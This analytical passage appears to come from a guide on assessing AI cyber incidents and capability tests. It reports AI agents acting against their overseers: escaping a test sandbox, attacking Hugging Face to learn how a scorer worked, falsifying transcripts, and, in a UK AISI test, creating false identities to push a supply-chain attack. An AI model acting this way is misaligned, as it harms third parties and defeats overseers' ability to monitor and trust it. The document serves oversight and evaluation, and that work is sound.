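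Security researchers soon complained that they had too little to check. The report names no victims and gives no network addresses, file fingerprints or other indicators that defenders could look for in their own logs. It also does not set out the evidence for blaming the Chinese state. Anthropic may have had good reasons for some of these omissions, since victims often want privacy and the group used common tools. The company said it had notified the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, so governments may have received far more than the public did.

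An Anthropic official testified about the case at a House Homeland Security hearing that December. Lawmakers could question the company's claims, but they were still hearing about the campaign from the company that had reported it. On the published evidence, it's reasonable to believe that a capable group used Claude in real intrusions, because Anthropic could watch the accounts directly. But the attribution to China and the 80 to 90 per cent figure depend on analysis that nobody outside the company can repeat.

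### What Hugging Face knew before it knew the culprit

The Hugging Face case is easier to check because the victim investigated the intrusion before it knew who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. The company used an AI model to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events. It found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. It also concluded that a system of AI agents had driven the attack from end to end.

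That conclusion held up, but Hugging Face's guesses about the source did not. The agents were running inside OpenAI, which had deliberately reduced their safeguards for a test. Hugging Face had wondered whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open model, and nothing in its logs showed that the agents were being tested.

OpenAI didn't know either. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged strange activity on OpenAI's systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its clean-up. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside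 account during its investigation.

OpenAI and Hugging Face separately collected records that matched, which is strong evidence for attribution and better than a confession alone. In late July, Hugging Face published a more detailed analysis, which counted more than 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026). Because OpenAI contributed to that analysis, the first disclosure is the better independent check.

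Hugging Face has interests too. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reported that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for OpenAI to give independent researchers the agents' complete records and to provide $100 million in computing resources for the Hugging Face community. The company promotes open models, and it emphasised that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack logs. An assessor should be careful with the victim's view of what the incident means for AI policy, but the matching credentials don't depend on that view.

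### How OpenAI's account changed

Only OpenAI could explain what the agents had been doing. It said they were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and had broken out of their sandbox to cheat. Its first statement was brief, and Fortune (2026) noted three days later that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Later evidence added details to OpenAI's account and changed the impression it gave.

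| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger model | "An even more capable pre-release model" than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, 28 July: a research prototype "never intended for public release". OpenAI, 26 August: comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The agents' aim | To get test solutions from Hugging Face's database | Outside investigators, 26 August: mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked |
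| Detection | OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | OpenAI, 26 August: the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack, and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| Other services | None mentioned | OpenAI, 28 July: the agents had used four accounts on four other services |

These changes don't prove bad faith. OpenAI had labelled its first findings preliminary, and investigators often revise a motive. But a statement can be literally true and still reassure too much. On 28 July OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. Its August report is consistent with that, but adds details that readers couldn't have inferred from the July sentence. On 19 July, agents running on another internal model used material left over from the attack to regain administrator access to an OpenAI server. That model came from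 the same family as Astra, the company's next release, though OpenAI had trained it differently.

The August report also contains facts that embarrass OpenAI, which makes it more believable on those points. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of a server that supplied software to the test machines. They fixed the flaw they had found, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came from the new runs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signals.

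Even then the account may have been incomplete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, which carries Reuters' reporting from September, describes independent findings by a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller. He said OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent unusual files to the site as early as 13 May. Two outside experts agreed the activity matched the agents' known behaviour, though there was no evidence that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event. Its August report does describe an agent using an exposed login token that day to look for a file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Wiedermann-Moeller could test the company's account because he had evidence from outside its control.

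### Six days inside OpenAI

To find out why the agents had acted as they did, someone outside the company had to read their transcripts. OpenAI let in two staff members from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what they found in six days on the premises and is unusually open about what they couldn't examine.

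They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and about 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also showed why the agents attacked, which server logs could not. Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted route. They had found how to get the right answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks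 by submitting the answers they already had.

The first set of about 285 transcripts came from OpenAI's own search for signs of the intrusion, so it could easily have left out relevant agents. The investigators raised the problem, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set. The investigators then picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a useful test of a company's disclosure because the company doesn't choose which messages the investigators trace.

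The records were harder to trust because agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had made one command appear as another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. But by 19 July agents had administrator access to the systems that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out.

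The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and one didn't make clear that an act it was describing was deceptive. METR said it couldn't rule out that the model had lied. The investigators checked samples by hand, so the broad findings are probably sound, but individual anecdotes warrant more caution.

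OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. The questions didn't cover the May incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of its safeguards and response. The investigators couldn't run the research prototype, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they had to request data instead of searching for it themselves. They didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't try to confirm it. Both reports draw on records that OpenAI supplied, so an analyst who cites both is not citing two independent sources.

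OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. METR said that no unexplained redaction affected its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credit. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of its drafting choices, which is a reason to rely on the report more for its facts than for its tone.

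### What the authorities did

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after the FBI had been notified, as Axios reported. OpenAI's own dates fit that order. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* said it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that the culprit had turned out to be another AI company. Delangue said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

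The roles of CISA and CAISI are harder to establish. Neither company named either agency in its first public statement, but agencies often help in confidence, so they may still have helped. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman on 31 July to ask for a briefing, concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. Senate and Federal Trade Commission inquiries also followed.

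An agency needs the transcripts to learn whether the behaviour is likely to recur. In this case, the published analysis of the transcripts came from people OpenAI had invited. According to The Decoder, METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. A company with more to hide can decline as long as this is voluntary.

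### "Rogue" and "autonomous"

People were arguing in July about who was to blame, before most of this evidence came out. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Korea Times that talk of an AI acting on its own shifted some of the blame away from OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, and he argued that the AI had followed its instructions. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, agreed that there was no rogue agent. He argued that systems built for ExploitGym are meant to get around network restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

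Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said the agents had shown the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation using a language model. He was struck that they had picked Hugging Face as a target themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Fortune (2026) that the attack was unintended, had no human in the loop and did real harm.

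Cools's reading explains why the attack was possible and why it lasted. OpenAI turned off filters that METR thought would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some for days, and connected them to a shared server. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way, so many agents had a task they could complete only by cheating. Staff also let testing continue after the June alarm.

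But his claim that the AI followed its instructions is wrong on the most important point. METR found that each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw and warned that any other route would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and put enormous effort into getting round it. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in anyway. Shea-Blymyer's reading better explains these facts, the agents' choice of target and their division of labour. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

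"Rogue" still suggests more than anyone has shown, because it makes people think of a model that has turned against its makers. These agents were trying to pass their makers' test, and METR did not examine whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. "Autonomous" is more useful, but only if an assessor says which part of the work it describes. Companies used the word for both of these cases, which differ in almost every respect.

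| | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | Human operators | The agents |
| Who approved the main steps? | Human operators | Nobody |
| What had people asked for? | Break-ins, disguised as defensive testing | A solution to a hacking exercise by one permitted route |
| What happened to the safeguards? | The operators tricked the model | OpenAI had reduced them for the test |

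An agency that classified both incidents as "autonomous AI attacks" would draw the wrong lesson from at least one of them. The response to GTG-1002 is mostly to catch the people behind it and strengthen the safeguards against false stories. After the Hugging Face incident, the most urgent tasks were to secure the test environment and find out why so many agents had ignored a clear limit.

### Four checks

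Both cases suggest what an assessor should ask for before accepting a company's account.

- **Logs that the AI could not change.** The best ones sit on systems that the agents never controlled, and someone should copy them before the clean-up begins.
- **A second party's records.** These are most valuable if the second party wrote them before it heard the company's version. For GTG-1002, an agency could ask the confirmed victims in confidence whether their own logs show the break-ins on the dates Anthropic gives. A consultant who works only from the company's files is not a second party in this sense. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its findings, but retained it to assist the company's lawyers, an arrangement that can keep an expert's work confidential.
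- **The raw transcripts.** A summary leaves the company to decide what mattered. If there are too many transcripts to read, the assessor should choose the sample, and should avoid relying on the model under investigation to interpret it.
- **The exact instructions.** These include the wording of the task, what the agents could read about how the test would score them, and any messages from other agents. METR noted that agents may have taken requests on the message board for orders, and an OpenAI researcher told the team that the agents' training had taught them to cooperate in certain cases. Whether that training helped to cause the attack was one of the questions OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out.

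## Testing the model: what government evaluators can establish

Government evaluators can usually run the model they are testing, whereas METR's investigators couldn't run the research prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators can repeat a task, change one condition and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a log. They need the developer's consent, because neither American nor British national law obliges a company to hand over a model for testing.

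### Access by agreement

CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. By the time it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that evaluators from other agencies may take part and that the agreements allow testing before and after release.

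Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with reduced safeguards or none, which lets evaluators measure what the model is able to do. An evaluator who sees a model refuse to write an attack learns something about its safeguards, but not whether it could have written the attack. The public can't get the tested version, so a reader who assumes the results describe the public one will overestimate what a criminal with an ordinary account can do.

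In early May the Commerce Department presented CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing. But the order Trump signed on 2 June lets the NSA's director decide which models it covers. Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". The draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of early access to a model, and some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order allows 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis.

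The White House gave the agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark of cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes "covered". Developers can ask whether a model they are still building reaches that level. Secrecy helps because a company that knew the tasks could train its model on them. But the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so most outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is sensible. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order contains no specifics on safety testing. A benchmark of cyber abilities wouldn't measure how often a model goes beyond its instructions.

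### A simulated company network

UK AISI publishes far more about its methods than the NSA does. Its best-known test is The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and moving from one machine to another. The agent uses Kali Linux, a standard collection of security tools. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

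In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 managed 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

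Ten attempts are very few. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result. Suppose that every attempt is independent and has the same chance *p* of success. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is then

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* attempts succeed. The lower end of the interval is the value of *p* at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. That is 6.7 per cent. The upper end, where three or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, is 65.2 per cent. So three successes in ten fit a model that succeeds once in 15 attempts, and they also fit one that succeeds in nearly two out of three.

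The same calculation for the other models gives ranges that overlap heavily.

| Model | Finished the attack | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |

The rise from three successes to six could be due to chance rather than a doubling of ability. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to between 21 and 40 per cent.

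Better evidence that the newer version improved comes from Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second simulated network, which is built around industrial equipment. The April version couldn't finish it, while the newer one finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed is also more informative than the number of completions, because it reflects how far the failed attempts got. An official who wants to know whether one model is better than another should ask for those figures before the headline count.

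Three successes are enough to prove that the April version could carry out the whole attack on this network without human help, and an attacker may need only one success. Even if the true success rate were 6.7 per cent, the bottom of the interval, someone who could make ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. On a real network the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a failed one might alert the defenders or lead them to fix the vulnerability.

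UK AISI's network had no defenders and lacked the defensive software that many companies run, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, and said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones. The confidence interval measures only chance variation between attempts on this one network, so more attempts wouldn't show how the model would do on a different one.

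The test also stopped Mythos Preview at a token limit while it was still making progress, so an attacker with more money or patience might succeed more often than 3 times in 10. In the April attempt on Cooling Tower, the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested. Officials therefore can't conclude from that failure that the model is unable to attack such equipment.

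Evaluators also run out of hard tasks. UK AISI keeps a separate set of shorter exercises and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It uses them to find the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend. But only six exercises take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a token limit set low to keep models comparable. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest. The results clearly show that models are completing longer tasks, but not exactly how long a task the newest models can complete.

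Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes another objection from sceptics, who noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster. It doesn't show that the test results were wrong, because evaluators test these models without the safeguards that the public versions have, and because not every successful attack would come to light quickly.

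### The evaluator's own incident

In July 2026, one of UK AISI's own tests became an alarming AI incident. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. The behaviour had been going on since 25 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

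The institute had been using seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity. Staff reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
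|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

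The runs in the table were not independent, so it would be a mistake to convert the counts into rates (21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol) and calculate confidence intervals as for the simulated network. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. The figures are therefore poor evidence of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way, though they are good evidence that it can.

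The conditions also make the cause hard to establish. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several that were out of bounds, but it didn't explain how they could use the open internet, as OpenAI noted in its account. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had given the agents an open connection. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that connection and the disabled classifiers.

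Willison is right that the set-up made the attacks possible, and UK AISI largely accepts this. But an open connection doesn't explain why an agent invented people to deceive a stranger. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain it either, since agents sometimes acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. UK AISI thinks very hard tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions, which fits what METR found in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack.

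An assessor should treat UK AISI's account with the same care as a company's, because the institute designed the test, failed to watch it as it ran, investigated the result and wrote the public report. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. GitHub, which has its own records, confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. UK AISI said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

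Evaluators can use simulations to study the same behaviour without involving a real maintainer. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Simulations allow repeated, comparable runs, which the July incident didn't provide. But the agent may behave differently if it detects that the maintainer is simulated.

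### "Almost all of our classified systems"

The NSA's test of Mythos became far better known than any of UK AISI's, although the public knows almost nothing about how the NSA ran it. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that developers should have to submit advanced models for testing before release. He said that General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks, but in hours". Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* traces how the remark spread.

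The Economist quoted Warner accurately on 14 June. Within about a week, social media users had turned his words into "NSA confirms a breach". The agency had confirmed nothing, and according to Straight Arrow, nobody had broken in from outside. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, posted a correction on 21 June. He thought the line should not be read literally, because the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He had quoted it to convey how powerful Mythos was, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

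Joshi's correction also gained unestablished details in the retelling. He had written "I think" and "surely", which suggests he was inferring the test conditions, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems* stated as fact that the testers had paired Mythos with "other defensive tools" in a simulated environment. It dated the test to 11 June, which Straight Arrow gives as the date of Warner's remark. It also applied the claim to the NSA's systems, although Rudd's "our" could have meant the NSA, the military or the whole government.

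Accounts also differ on what Mythos did. Warner said it "broke into" systems. Straight Arrow, relying on the International Business Times, describes a red-team exercise in which the NSA reportedly used Mythos to probe its classified networks for weaknesses. These could be two descriptions of one test, but they could also be different results. Finding a weakness is different from exploiting it to enter a system, and a tester who gets in may still not reach anything important. A model that only listed flaws in almost every system within hours would be very useful to defenders and worrying in the wrong hands, but it wouldn't have broken into those systems, as Warner said Mythos did.

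The NSA has not published its findings. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which systems the testers chose and whether anyone was defending them. Classified networks are normally separate from the public internet, so the testers presumably had to place Mythos inside or give it a connection, skipping the hardest part of a real attack. It also matters how much of the work was done by people and other software. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for the agency's operations, though neither outlet connects them with this test. "Not in weeks" implies a comparison with human testers, but no public record shows how long the NSA's own people take on the same systems.

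It's still reasonable to believe that a test took place and that its result impressed the NSA's director, since Rudd was in a position to know and Warner's committee oversees his agency. But the public has only Warner's recollection of Rudd's summary, which Warner offered in support of a policy he wanted. Tom's Hardware suggested that the test explained the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued the day after the hearing, but the timing alone can't establish that.

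UK AISI's "3 of 10" is stronger evidence than "almost all", though it sounds much less frightening, because the institute described the target, the budget and the missing defences. Another laboratory could use those details to run a similar test.

### Chinese models

Governments can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation, because anyone can download its weights and run it. This has made several Chinese models easier to examine than American ones. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. It was only modestly better at cyber tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model.

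UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that by the summer of 2026 the best open models had the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short exercises as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, but on the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has so few of them. It also warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the recent jump in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

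The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at The Last Ones with the full token budget cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if DeepSeek sometimes succeeds, and it did worse on this network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models when it came out.

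In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, and published the first results four days before the company's promised deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most successful American models finished it in 6 and 7 (CAISI, 2026). The number of completions is again weak evidence, since one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. Two other results separate the models better. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run its own commands on the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

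Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the 16 that UK AISI recorded for Opus 4.6, which was released about five months earlier. That fits the estimated gap of four to seven months, although results from one simulated network are weak evidence.

The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison, which is the right way to compare what the models can do. But ordinary users of the American models face those safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. Someone with bad intentions might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model. Once people have copies of the weights, the developer also can't monitor every user, ban an account or withdraw the model.

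These comparisons cover only models that a Chinese company has chosen to offer. A foreign government can test a closed model as a customer if it is sold online, but it can't remove the filters or see unreleased versions without the developer's help. For a system that a Chinese company or ministry keeps to itself, governments have to rely on intelligence, such as intercepted messages, human sources and records of computer chip purchases. This can reveal that a system exists and perhaps what its owners think of it, but not how it would score on The Last Ones. The published gap could therefore be too wide if the best Chinese systems are secret, or too narrow, since CAISI has tested unreleased American models.

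The American models are foreign to UK AISI too, and its access to them depends partly on the US government. Straight Arrow reported that the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut the institute off from Mythos. By late July, however, the institute was running Mythos 5.

### Intent, frequency and defended targets

Evaluators can establish what a model is able to do with a given prompt, set of tools and budget. Officials usually want to know more, starting with what the model was trying to do. UK AISI is still uncertain when, or whether, the agent in its July incident understood that it was deceiving real people, according to its technical report, which Willison quotes. The evidence from the agent's written reasoning is mixed. The agent's understanding matters because an agent that mistakes a real website for part of a game needs a different remedy from one that knows the site is real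 and carries on.

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. In April, UK AISI reported on an experiment in which OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in a sandbox, identified the institute by name and one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. An agent that detects a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, or take more risks because it treats nothing as real. UK AISI also found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A high score may therefore reflect a shortcut rather than the intended skill, so someone has to review how the model got its answer.

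Evaluators also can't establish how often a model will act harmfully in ordinary use. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without a harmful act, they can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. A rate of 0.3 per cent would still mean 3,000 failures in a million tasks. The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble what customers ask for. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

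Some behaviour appears only after weeks of use. Anthropic spent 24 hours checking Mythos Preview for signs that it might act against its instructions before letting staff use it widely as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged later, while the company was monitoring internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that governments and companies should therefore rely less on testing before release and more on gradual deployment with live monitoring. The 30-day period in Trump's order is longer, but it still comes before most of the use that would reveal such behaviour. Testing in that period may also not cover the version that customers get, which matters because UK AISI's results differed between two versions of Mythos Preview.

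UK AISI is building simulated networks with active monitoring and staff who respond to attacks, to test models against defended targets. Until results from those are available, the best public evidence comes from real incidents. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, a company with a security team. The Mythos 5 agent failed against a volunteer who read the code carefully, and UK AISI judged that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

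## Weighing the evidence: the American outages of November 2026

Between Thursday 12 and Tuesday 17 November 2026, faults disrupted Microsoft's email, departures from every American airport, a large payroll system, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA's internal network. Officials had to say within hours whether someone had attacked the country, while engineers were still working and each organisation held its own logs. They could not rerun the failures the way UK AISI can rerun a test. Intelligence agencies have established methods for such judgements, and the November outages are a good case for trying them because enough of the causes are now known to check the early answers.

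### Grading sources and comparing explanations

One old method is to give every report two grades. The US Army prints a version of the scheme in its field manual on human intelligence, FM 2-22.3 (2006). A letter from A to E rates how reliable the source has been, and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F and 6 mean that nobody can judge. Analysts keep the grades separate because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. A 1 requires confirmation from independent sources. Senator Warner, who spoke in June about Mythos and the classified systems, might rate a B because he had good access. But his account was second-hand and unconfirmed, so the information rates a 3 at best, "possibly true".

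Richards Heuer, a veteran CIA officer, set out a method for choosing between explanations, called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He had noticed that analysts tend to pick the explanation that looks most likely and then collect evidence for it. In his method, they list every reasonable explanation, then take one piece of evidence at a time and ask how well it fits each of them. Evidence that fits every explanation can't help them choose, however striking it is. In Heuer's example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it hardly helps to decide which illness the patient has. Analysts try to eliminate explanations and keep the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it. Finally, they check whether their answer depends on one or two doubtful items and write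 down which future events would change it.

Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They found mixed evidence that it reduced the bias that worried Heuer, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent. The method still makes people write down the rival explanations, which few did publicly that November.

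American intelligence agencies must word their conclusions according to Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, and explain any change in a judgement. It also assigns numerical ranges to the words analysts use to express probability.

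| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms express likelihood, which is how probable a judgement is. Confidence is how good the evidence behind the judgement is, and agencies usually grade it high, moderate or low. Someone who has never seen a particular coin and someone who has tossed it 10,000 times may both put the chance of heads at 50 per cent, but only the second has good evidence for that figure. Because readers confuse likelihood with confidence, ICD 203 forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence.

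### Six disruptions and their causes

The public record of what went wrong is good for two of the six disruptions and thin for the rest.

| Disruption | Cause given | Who gave it | Public record by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Software defect, extra traffic and missing server capacity | Microsoft | Preliminary report of 16 November |
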